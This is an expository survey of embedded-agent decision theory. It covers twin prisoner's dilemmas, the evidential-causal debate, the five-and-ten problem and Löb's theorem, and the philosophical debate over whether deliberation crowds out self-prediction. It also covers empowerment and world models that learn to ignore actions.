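Let $p$ be the probability that the other robot makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. An evidential robot expects $3p$ from sharing and $p+5(1-p)$ from keeping, so it shares when

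$$3p > 5-4p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\tfrac57\approx 0.71.$$

At $p=0.9$, sharing is worth 2.7 and keeping 1.4. With an exact copy, the values are 3 and 1.

A causal robot assigns probability $q$ to the other robot sharing, and holds $q$ fixed while it compares its own options. Keeping then has a higher expected payoff, by $5q+(1-q)-3q = 1+q$, which is positive for every $q$. Two causal robots therefore earn 1 each, while two evidential robots that know they are copies earn 3 each.

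### Copies that have to discover each other

Agents usually don't know in advance how similar they are. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy of it. If the other isn't a copy, the agent assumes its policy was drawn independently from the same prior over policies. The two agents are in fact copies, so they make the same move in every round, and each match is evidence that they are copies.

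With these rewards, cooperating gains 1 if the other agent is a copy and loses 1 if it isn't, so an agent cooperates once the probability that it is facing a copy exceeds one half. If $m$ is the prior probability that an independently drawn policy would have made the moves seen so far, the agent cooperates when $\alpha > m/(1+m)$.

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the prior gives a weight of 0.05 to the policy of always defecting, and the moves of all other policies look like coin tosses.

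| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m$ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.60 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents always cooperate. But $m$ can't fall below 0.05 while they defect, because an independent opponent might always defect. If $\alpha$ were below 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, the agents would defect forever, even though they are identical.

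### Embedded equilibria

Game theory usually describes stable play as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues propose two alternatives that do not assume the other players' policies stay fixed.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own conditional predictions, and those predictions are correct about everything that happens, though they may be wrong about what would follow an action the agent never takes. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one account of how their policies are related, and use it to predict what would follow such an action. Mutual cooperation between two copies of the same agent satisfies both definitions if, under that account, copies act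 alike.

Their convergence theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which every agent sees all moves and knows its own rewards. For any margin $\varepsilon$, there is a finite time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents play a subjective embedded equilibrium with predictions within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The theorem assumes that the agents plan perfectly and that their hypotheses contain a grain of truth, which reflective oracles can supply. It also assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that each agent gives every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise, $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ would be undefined for some actions and the agent couldn't compare them. If all the agents also share a mixture over universes, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium.

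### Why simple universes contain similar agents

The agents in the example cooperated only because $\alpha$ was large enough. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a large $\alpha$. A universal prior gives a universe a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, two unrelated policies take 200. Two copies might take 110, with 10 bits for the instruction to run the same policy again. They measure this saving by

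$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\nu$ is the rest of the universe, including the other agent. In this example $S$ is about 90 bits. They prove that a universal prior never treats policy and environment as independent, and that for some pairs $S$ is larger than any number one cares to name.

The theorem doesn't imply that $\alpha$ is large. The universe with two copies outweighs any particular universe with two unrelated 100-bit policies by a factor of $2^{90}$, but the second agent could have any of up to $2^{100}$ policies of that length. $\alpha$ depends on the weight of the copy hypothesis relative to all of them together, and this depends mainly on the length of the instruction to run the same policy again. If that instruction takes 10 bits and the unrelated policies have a combined weight near 1, $\alpha$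 is only about 0.001.

An agent that links its beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the environment predicts at least as well, on average, as one that uses the same prior but keeps the two separate. The average is taken over the agent's own prior, so this mathematical result would hold even if similar agents were rare. The better reasons to expect similarity are empirical. Developers deploy many agents built on one base model, organisms share genes, and unrelated agents often arrive at similar solutions to the same problem.

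### When the correlation is real

In the prize-or-frog problem, conditioning on its own pick made the agent certain of a prize it had no evidence for. In the twin game, the same operation gives the correct forecast. In both cases, the choice and the thing it is evidence about have a common cause, but the cases differ in whether that cause still governs the choice when the agent chooses for itself. The prize's location influenced the expert's pick but doesn't influence the imitator's. The twins' choices both come from one program, and an agent's deliberation is that program running, so a copy with the same inputs decides the same way.

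A correlation in past records may fail this test even when it involves another agent. Suppose a dispatcher told both courier robots each day whether to share their maps, and their choices matched on 95% of days. Then one robot gets its own planner, while the other still obeys the dispatcher, who orders sharing on half of all days. Conditioning on the record gives sharing a value of 2.85 and keeping a value of 1.2, but the true values are now 1.5 and 3.

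Randomness can also remove the correlation between the choices of real copies. In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues analyse, the agents' moves within a round are independent in each universe, so the correlation comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. Suppose two copies draw their choices separately from a shared policy, and the agent thinks this policy is equally likely to share maps 90% or 10% of the time. The agent then expects its copy to share with probability 0.82 if it shares its own map, and 0.18 if it keeps it. The choices match with probability 0.82, which is above 5/7, so the agent should share.

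Now suppose the agent has learned that the policy shares 90% of the time. It expects its copy to share with probability 0.9 whatever it does, so sharing is worth 2.7 and keeping is worth 4.6. Learning the policy has removed its evidential reason to cooperate. If it acts on these values, it always keeps its map, so its model of itself as sharing 90% of the time is wrong.

### What learning can correct

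An agent with the right hypotheses soon discovers that some correlations are false. The imitator in the prize-or-frog problem had no hypothesis in which its own picks were uninformed. Suppose an embedded agent gives a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that its picks are uninformed, and the rest to universes in which they are always right. At first it assigns a probability of 0.995 to finding a prize, but the first frog rules out every universe in which its picks are always right. Since it finds a frog half the time, the delusion lasts two trials on average.

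This works because the agent sees the results of its actions, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay false. The robot with the new planner begins by sharing every day and soon learns that the other robot shares only half the time, which lowers its value for sharing to 1.5. If its model estimates the other robot's behavior separately for sharing and keeping, it still believes that the other robot would keep its map 95% of the time if it kept its own, so it values keeping at 1.2. It therefore goes on sharing forever and never finds out that keeping would earn 3.

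Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which two agents hold beliefs that can't both be true. Each player chooses A, B or C. They get 2 each if both choose A, and a player who chooses B or C against A gets 7. If neither chooses A, the first player gets 6 when their choices match and 1 when they differ, while the second gets 1 when they match and 6 when they differ. Both always choose A. The first player believes that if it switched to B, the other would turn out to have chosen C, and that if it switched to C, the other would turn out to have chosen B. The second believes that if it switched, the first would turn out to have made the same choice. Each therefore expects to get only 1 by switching, so neither switches and their beliefs go untested. Their play is a subjective embedded equilibrium, but no single account of how their choices are related could make it an embedded equilibrium.

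When agents are also unsure about their rewards, the concept of a subjective embedded equilibrium rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from the policy brings zero reward from then on. Beliefs like this can keep causal agents from changing their policy too. Evidential agents have an additional reason not to change, because they can treat the departure itself as a sign that they live in a bad universe.

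Random exploration repaired Self-AIXI, but it has a side effect here. Suppose one twin defects because of its private random number. The other twin probably draws a different number and still cooperates, in which case the defector earns 5. An agent that doesn't distinguish random defections from deliberate ones will learn that defecting earns more, although its twin would have matched a deliberate defection. In effect, private randomness turns the action into an intervention, so the agent learns $P(o\mid do(a))$ when its decision rule requires $P(o\mid a)$. Meulemans and colleagues leave exploration by embedded agents to future work.

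### The causal theorist's objection

A causal theorist accepts that the twins' choices are correlated but denies that this is a reason to share, because one robot's choice doesn't cause the other's. If the other robot shares, keeping earns 5 instead of 3, and if the other keeps, keeping earns 1 instead of 0. On this view, the evidential robot gives up reward to receive good news about its twin.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent outside the system it models, because $do(a)$ describes an action that disturbs the system from outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is one of the processes in the universe, so there is no outside disturbance. They say that treating the choice as an intervention would discard evidence, leading to less accurate predictions and worse results, such as mutual defection between twins.

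The objection to causal agents based on their results is stronger than the one based on their predictions. A causal agent can condition on everything it knows when it makes forecasts, and use interventions only to compare its options. Two causal twins can therefore correctly predict that both will defect, but they still earn 1 each, while evidential twins earn 3 each. The causal theorist can answer that the evidential robot was lucky to have a partner that shared, and that it would have earned 5 by keeping its own map. But no exact copy could have kept its map while its twin shared, so the two sides disagree about whether an impossible outcome should count in the comparison.

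An agent's being part of the universe does not make every correlation a sound basis for its choices. The imitator in the prize-or-frog problem is as much a part of its universe as a twin is. The reply works only if the agent's hypotheses correctly describe how it chooses, including for the actions it rejects.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a different argument against causal decision theory, quoted in a discussion of *ECL potential objections and FAQ*. A person must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world causes them to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins \$10 if P is true and loses \$1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins \$1 if P is true and loses \$10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays \$9 more whether P is true or false, and nobody can change the past, so Ahmed argues that a causal theorist must take it. But in a deterministic world, whoever takes Bet 1 loses \$1 and whoever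 takes Bet 2 wins \$1. One commenter saw no case for Bet 1 even on causal grounds, because the person could be said to cause P to be true by taking Bet 2. That answer avoids the loss by giving people causal influence over the past, but the dominance argument for Bet 1 depends on their having none.

A causal agent can also cooperate because it has a false belief about what it controls. Meulemans and colleagues repeat their example with agents that use interventions but give a prior weight of $\alpha$ to an environment that copies their moves. These agents start to cooperate under the same condition, $\alpha>m/(1+m)$. They believe their cooperation causes the other agent's, while the evidential agents believe it is only evidence of the other agent's cooperation. Since the twins always make the same move, neither kind of agent could tell from its observations which belief is right.

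## Can an agent predict a choice it has not yet made?

Embedded Bayesian agents assign a probability to each action while they are still choosing among them. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent should have no such probabilities, a view Levi summarized by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. Dawid's person with a headache fits this view, because they forecast what would follow from each choice but assign no probability to the choice itself.

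In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the thesis that deliberating about a choice prevents an agent from predicting it. The weak thesis is that an agent gives none of its current options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi allows an agent to predict other people's choices and its own later ones. The strong thesis also permits conditional probabilities, such as the probability of getting wet given that one leaves the umbrella at home.

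But the strong thesis reaches beyond the options themselves. If an event $E$ depends on whether the agent does $A$, then

$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not } A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \text{not } A)}.$$

The courier robot arrives on time with probability 0.9 through the yard and 0.3 through the corridor. If it expects to be on time with probability 0.87, it must give the yard a probability of (0.87 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.95. So a robot that can't predict its route can't predict its arrival. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives the example of a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he couldn't assign a probability to his choice while deliberating, he couldn't assign one to her worrying either.

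### Bets on one's own act

Spohn and Levi start from a common way of measuring belief, the fair betting rate. If a bet pays 200 when it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, their fair betting rate is 90/200, so their probability of rain is 0.45.

Spohn argued in 1977 that the measure breaks down for one's own acts. Suppose an agent values act A at 4 less than act B, and someone offers it a bet on A:

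| Price of the bet | Payment if the agent does A | Price ÷ payment | Net gain | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | Take the bet and do A |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | Refuse the bet and do B |

Both bets have the same odds, but only the first is worth taking, because its gain makes up for the lower value of A. The agent's response depends on the gain, not the odds, so it has no betting rate for A. If a probability is a betting rate, the agent has no probability for A either.

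Rabinowicz objects that the argument requires the agent to be certain of doing A after taking the bet. If the agent is certain because it is sure of its own rationality, it can also be certain which act it would choose without the bet, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz repairs the argument by noting that merely offering a good bet makes A more probable, so the agent's response can't show how probable A was before the offer.

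Rabinowicz accepts the repaired argument but concludes only that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek agrees, and gives the example of someone who is highly confident of falling asleep tonight. A bet that paid them a million dollars for falling asleep would make them much less confident, but that doesn't show that they had no degree of confidence before the bet was offered.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that avoids the problem, in which the agent agrees to either buy or sell a bet on A at a set price, whichever the other party demands. Because the agent has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives it no extra reason to do A or to avoid it. Suppose its probability for A is 0.7 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 7, buying and selling are both worth 0 on average. At a price of 6, buying is worth 1 and selling −1, so an agent that guards against the worst case refuses.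 It accepts only at 7, so its probability can be inferred from the price. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete ignorance is rare, so the arrangement gives the probability a meaning but isn't a practical way to measure it.

### If only the best option is possible

Levi uses bets to reach a different conclusion. Suppose A is worth 10 to the agent and B is worth 6, and someone offers a bet that pays 5 if the agent does A.

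1. The agent can take the bet and do A, which makes a profit at any price below 5.
2. Its fair betting rate for A is therefore 1. If this is also its probability, it is certain that it will do A.
3. An act that the agent is certain it won't do is not open to it, so B is no longer an option.
4. Only the best option is left, and the rule "choose the best option" excludes nothing.
5. A rule of choice must sometimes exclude something, so the agent should not assign probabilities to its options.

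Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, denies that this makes such probabilities incoherent. An agent may have them but can't use them to calculate expected values, so Levi considers them useless for deliberation.

Rabinowicz rejects the second step. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, an agent may be willing to bet on A and do A, but not to take the bet by itself. Levi replies that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the act, so there is no room for doubt about whether it will do A. An agent that considers the bet by itself has stopped treating A as something to decide.

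Hájek's objections don't depend on how the bet is offered. An agent may doubt that it will choose rationally. Even if it is certain that it will choose the best option, it may not yet know which option that is. And a diner who is certain of ordering red wine can still order white. The argument is hardest to defend when an agent has not yet found its best option, which is usually why it deliberates.

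### Whether the probabilities are any use

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't mention bets. To choose, an agent compares how good the results of each act would be. This requires the probability of each result given the act, but not the probability of the act. Since the decision doesn't use the act's probability, there is no reason to say the agent assigns one.

Rabinowicz replies that uselessness is not a good enough reason for an agent to give up a belief. Someone who predicted in the morning, from good evidence, that they would order red wine still has that evidence at dinner. Such a prediction can even save effort, because an unattractive option that the agent will probably reject needs less thought.

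Some decisions seem to need these probabilities. In a well-known problem called Death in Damascus, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death is waiting in whichever city it predicted he would choose. Suppose its predictions are right 90% of the time:

| Probability he gives to staying in Damascus | Probability that Death is in Damascus | Safer city |
|---|---|---|
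| 0.8 | 0.74 | Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | Damascus |

Causal decision theory compares the cities while holding fixed the probability that Death is in each one. The more the man leans toward one city, the more dangerous it looks. Hájek cites work by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius in which a deliberating agent repeatedly revises the probabilities of its acts until they settle. In this case, they can settle at 0.5 for each city.

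Spohn's premise therefore holds for an evidential agent, which needs only conditional probabilities, but it can fail for a causal one. The causal courier robot in the twin prisoner's dilemma needed a probability that its twin would share its map. If the twin is an exact copy, that probability must equal the robot's own probability of sharing. Levi accepts that the thesis conflicts with causal decision theory and counts this against the theory.

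### Forecasting and deciding

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical volunteer whose thoughts a team of neuroscientists can control through a brain implant. The team tells the volunteer that it plans to send them for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer then predicts a walk without having decided to take one. Unlike a decision, which rests on reasons for acting, a prediction rests on evidence about what will happen.

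Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that this difference is what Spohn and Levi's thesis gets right. In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest, "Will you have toast today, and do you expect to order toast tomorrow?" The guest answers the first part by deciding and the second by forecasting. If the owner changes "tomorrow" to "today", the second part seems only to repeat the first, because a guest who is still deciding can answer it only by making the decision. Liu and Price take their explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran. People asked whether they believe it is raining think about the weather, not about their own minds. Similarly, people asked what they are about to do think about what would be best to do.

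This also bears on Hájek's complaint that an agent's probabilities would vanish when deliberation begins and return when it ends. Liu and Price compare the agent to a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. While she does, she has no definite degree of confidence, and she isn't being irrational. The comparison shows that such gaps can be harmless, but Marple has new evidence and a deliberating agent may have none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use Moran's account to explain it.

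They also grant that the thesis fails under a broad definition of "agent". A phone with access to its owner's past orders could predict the toast while the owner is still deciding. If the owner and the phone count as one agent, that agent predicts its own choice. An AI system with a planner and a separate self-model is similar. Rabinowicz describes a version of the thesis that fits such a system. In this version, one part of the mind keeps the forecast, and the part that chooses has no access to it.

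James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, argued against Levi that agents need beliefs about their own acts to understand how they cause those acts. But Joyce holds that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts an intention that is being formed as a kind of belief, while Levi reserves "prediction" for beliefs based on ordinary evidence. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, maintains that it is still deeply puzzling how a deliberating agent should treat evidence of what it is likely to do.

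### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce's account builds on the work of David Velleman, who holds that an intention is a belief. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that the agent has because it wants the expectation to come true, and that represents itself as having both of these features.

*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) gives an example in which Tamsin is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On Velleman's view, if she comes to believe that she will go to bed, the belief causes her to do so and is therefore true. The same holds if she comes to believe that she will stay up. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that an agent in this position can correctly affirm either of two incompatible predictions, which Velleman calls epistemic freedom. Even if Tamsin has gone to bed at ten every night for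 a year, she would not be mistaken to believe that she will stay up tonight, provided the belief keeps her up.

Joyce adds that such beliefs can grow gradually. As going to bed looks better to Tamsin, she becomes more confident that she will choose it, and that confidence is itself evidence that she will, until she is certain and has therefore decided. Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what it is likely to do.

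Self-fulfilment alone doesn't justify this conclusion. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a label on each face stating that the coin landed with that face up. The label that lands face up is always true, but evidence that the coin is biased still helps predict which label that will be. In their view, Tamsin may set her record aside because she is making a decision, and so is no longer trying to find out what she will do.

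Tamsin also can't choose between the two beliefs based on which is true, since either would be true if she adopted it. She has to compare how good the two evenings would be. An agent that is already certain of its choice may be unable to make that comparison.

### Actions with probability zero

Suppose an agent can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, wants only money, and is certain that it will take the \$5. The probability of any outcome $o$ given that it takes the \$10 is then

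$$P(o\mid \text{take } \$10)=\frac{P(o \text{ and take } \$10)}{P(\text{take } \$10)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

A program that compares the two bills has to put some number in place of this undefined value:

| Value filled in for taking the \$10 | What the agent takes | Its certainty that it would take the \$5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$5 | Confirmed |
| 10 | \$10 | Refuted |

The laws of probability permit either number. An agent that fills in 0 never takes the \$10, so it never learns that the number is wrong.

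Some philosophers, including Hájek, treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The agent can then assign a value to taking the \$10 even if it is certain not to take it, but this approach doesn't determine what the correct value is. The weak thesis prevents the problem from arising, because it rules out certainty about a choice the agent is still making.

### The five-and-ten problem

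Researchers on embedded agency study a version in which the agent reasons by logical proof instead of probability. The agent knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. It takes the \$5 if it finds such a proof and the \$10 otherwise.

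An agent that searches for long enough always takes the \$5, even though this design looks safe. Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0".

1. If $S$ has a proof, the agent finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes the \$5.
2. It then gets \$5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. It doesn't take the \$10. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of $S$ is true as well.
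4. A proof of $S$ would therefore make $S$ true, and the agent can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.

So $S$ has a proof, and the agent takes the \$5. It has made no logical error, but its statement about the \$10 is true only because it does not take the \$10. The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* identifies the mistake as inferring an action's value from the fact that one chose it.

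Programmers could instead have the agent search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that gives a value for each bill. It would take the \$10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But if the world's program is harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer while the misleading one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

A little uncertainty about the agent's own choice doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent takes the \$10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent always loses the money. The probability of taking the \$10 is then small but positive, so the conditional value of taking it is defined and equals 0. The undamaged agent still takes the \$5 because it treats taking the \$10 as a sign of damage.

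### Exploration, intervention and withholding the prediction

Random exploration, which also repaired Self-AIXI, lets the agent learn what the other bill is worth. If it picks a bill at random in 2% of rounds, it takes the \$10 in about 1% of all rounds. Once it learns that this bill pays \$10, it switches to it and earns \$9.95 per round on average. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could conclude that the \$10 is worth taking only in exploratory rounds.

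But exploration only reveals what happens when the agent acts unexpectedly. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a variant with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent and rewards it for being likely to take the \$5. Suppose the reward is \$100 whenever the predictor expects the \$5:

| What the agent usually takes | Total if it takes the \$5 | Total if it takes the \$10 |
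|---|---|---|
| \$5 | \$105 | \$110 |
| \$10 | \$5 | \$10 |

The predictor can't foresee random choices, so its expectation is the same whether or not the agent explores. Whatever its habit, the agent learns from exploring that taking the \$10 pays \$5 more. It therefore ends up taking the \$10 almost every time and earning \$10, when a habit of taking the \$5 would have earned it \$105.

Intervention doesn't require any trials. To value $do(\text{take } \$10)$, the agent sets the action in its model and works out what follows, without dividing by the action's probability. It gets the right answer of \$10 even if it is certain to take the \$5. The cosmic ray no longer matters, because setting an action is not evidence about its causes. In the predictor variant, though, intervention leaves the predictor's expectation fixed, which leads to the same mistake as exploration. Intervention also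 requires a model of what depends on the action. An agent that reasons by proof has only the two programs, which allow just one action, so it would need another way to work out what the alternative would lead to.

The third remedy is to withhold the self-model's forecast until the planner has chosen, which turns Spohn and Levi's thesis into a design rule. The planner values each bill without the forecast, so it can't infer that taking the \$10 must be bad because it is going to take the \$5. But it still needs a correct value for the \$10 from its world model. If the values it assigns also reflect how its choice is related to the predictor's expectation, it can take the \$5 in the variant and earn \$105.

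A planner that isn't given its action's probability may still be able to calculate it from something else, as the courier robot could from its chance of arriving on time. The designer would also have to withhold every forecast that depends on the choice.

Other predictors may also tell the agent what they expect it to do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that even full information about an agent and its situation may not be enough to predict a free choice. Suppose an agent is choosing between a \$5 bill and a \$10 bill, and always takes the one the predictor says it won't take. Any prediction the agent hears will be false, so the predictor can be right only if it keeps its prediction to itself. If the agent instead always takes the bill the predictor names, every announced prediction comes true, and the predictor decides which bill the agent gets.

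## How self-prediction changes what the agent takes to be under its control

An agent that is sure it will take the \$10 bill could still take the \$5 bill. Its choice settles which bill it gets, however predictable the choice is. Empowerment measures this kind of control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later senses. For a single action and the next state,

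$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s), \qquad I(A;S'\mid s)=\sum_a p(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s'\mid s,do(a))\,\|\,\bar p(s'\mid s)\big),$$

where $\bar p$ averages the predictions for all actions, weighted by $p(a)$. The information is zero if every action has the same result. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent that can stand still or move in four directions on an open grid has $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, and in a corner it has $\log_2 3 = 1.58$.

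The maximum covers all ways of choosing actions, including ones the agent would never use. Replacing $p(a)$ with the agent's self-model gives a different quantity, its predicted influence. With two bills, empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent is 99% sure which bill it will take, its predicted influence is

$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01 = 0.08 \text{ bits},$$

though nothing in the world has changed. An agent that reads its control off its own predictable behaviour will therefore underestimate it.

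The courier robot's routes show the same effect when results are uncertain:

| Distribution over routes | Chance of taking the yard | Information about arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| Action prior | 0.20 | 0.18 bits |
| Action posterior | 0.43 | 0.29 bits |
| Self-model | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| The distribution that maximises information | 0.53 | 0.30 bits |

Only the last row gives the robot's empowerment over its arrival, though its choice of route matters equally in all four.

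Assuming that all actions are equally likely doesn't fix the problem. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect. If the agent chooses evenly among them, the mutual information between its action and the outcome is only about 0.08 bits, because it rarely chooses the exceptional action. Its empowerment is 1 bit, since it could choose that action half the time.

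### When behaviour understates or overstates control

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the information a person's actions carry about later states never exceeds the person's empowerment. They simulated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, while the actions of a person who was equally likely to want each outcome, and always took the best action for it, carried an average of 0.497 bits. All of this information comes from uncertainty about the goal, so for anyone who knows the goal, the person's actions are fully predictable and carry no information. An agent usually knows its own goal, so a deterministic planner with a perfect self-model would estimate its own influence as zero.

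The ceiling holds only if the causes of the actions affect later states solely through those actions. If half of all days are wet, and a robot's former controller took the corridor on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days, the recorded routes carry 0.53 bits of information about rain. But the robot's empowerment over rain is zero, because empowerment is defined using $do(a)$.

High empowerment can come from control that isn't useful. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant can let a person either flip seven switches that nobody cares about or reach any of four goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the goals give 3.7. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would reach none of the goals.

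### World models that learn to ignore the action

An agent can underestimate its control even if it never calculates its predicted influence, because its world model may have learned from predictable behaviour. Suppose two actions always lead to different outcomes, and one of them makes up 99% of the actions in the training data. Ignoring the action then raises the model's average prediction loss by only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if both actions were equally common. Training therefore does little to teach the model what the rare action does.

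Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, studied this failure in video prediction models. A model trained on expert demonstrations could ignore an unusual command and show the robot approaching success anyway. They scored each model by how much its predictions improved when it received the action, and proved that this improvement can't exceed $I(A;S'\mid S)$ for the same states and actions. A model could still generalise correctly to actions missing from its data, but only by relying on assumptions beyond that data.

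In a small navigation task, the score correlated at 0.979 with how accurately the models simulated the environment. Part of this correlation is built in, because predicting better when given the action raises both measures.

Their remedy is to collect data that reveal the effects of actions. A robot gets one reward for transitions whose result makes its action easier to identify, and another for visiting states that are rare in the data. They tested this on a simulated arm that pushes a T-shaped block. The table shows how much of the arm's tip and the block the models predicted in the right place, from 0 to 1, when a weak imitation policy controlled the arm. The last column averages the lower of the two scores at each step.

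| Training data | Arm tip | Block | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.203 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.224 |
| 3,000 expert and 500 collected with both rewards | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.344 |
| 3,000 expert and 500 collected without the action reward | 0.481 | 0.405 | 0.344 |

The 500 extra episodes helped more than 297,000 extra demonstrations. But removing the reward for identifiable actions made almost no difference, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to that reward. When another policy deliberately pushed the block away from its goal, the model with 300,000 expert episodes still predicted the block better (0.282 compared with 0.201).

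A model that predicts an agent's future perfectly can still be useless for judging alternatives. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) describe an environment with a hidden bit. One action resets the bit with a fair coin toss, another holds it fixed, and the agent gets a noisy reading after each. Every further hold can make the agent more certain of the bit's value, so a model that covers all action sequences needs infinitely many states. If the agent never holds more than twice before resetting, a finite model predicts everything that happens. But that model has learned the agent's habits together with the environment, and it makes no prediction for a third hold.

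Realistic video is therefore poor evidence that a world model represents control. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends matched comparisons to check whether the requested change appears in the prediction and unrelated parts of the scene stay consistent.

### Predicting actions to find what they affect

Self-prediction can also help an agent find what it controls. If a later state reveals which action the agent took, and nothing else links the two, the action must have affected that state. Mutual information expresses this as a comparison between two predictions of the same action:

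$$I(A;S'\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(a\mid s,s')-\log_2 p(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first prediction comes from an inverse dynamics model and the second from the self-model. Only the inverse dynamics model receives the later state. Suppose the agent that usually takes the \$10 takes the \$5 this time. The later state shows the \$5 in its hand, which raises the probability of that action from 0.01 to 1, a gain of 6.6 bits. After its usual action, the gain is only 0.01 bits. Bateman and colleagues reward their robot for this kind of gain.

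Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, used action prediction to separate an agent from its background. Their method, ACRO, trains a network to predict an action from the current camera image and one up to 15 steps later. Let $s$ be the part of the world that the agent can affect and $e$ the rest, such as birds in the sky. If the two evolve separately, and the policy that produced the data ignored $e$, Bayes' rule gives

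$$p(a\mid s,e,s',e')=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(e'\mid e)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}p(s'\mid s,b)\,p(e'\mid e)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

The factor $p(e'\mid e)$ cancels, so the network can predict the action equally well without representing the birds. It still has to represent objects that the agent moves. In a grid where the agent could push a block, the network learned the positions of the agent and the block and discarded the background noise.

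Islam and colleagues froze the learned representation and trained controllers on it. On twelve sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots, ACRO scored 415.8 on average, compared with 270.0 to 363.9 for five other methods. ACRO also did best when the screen showed nine robots and the actions controlled only one.

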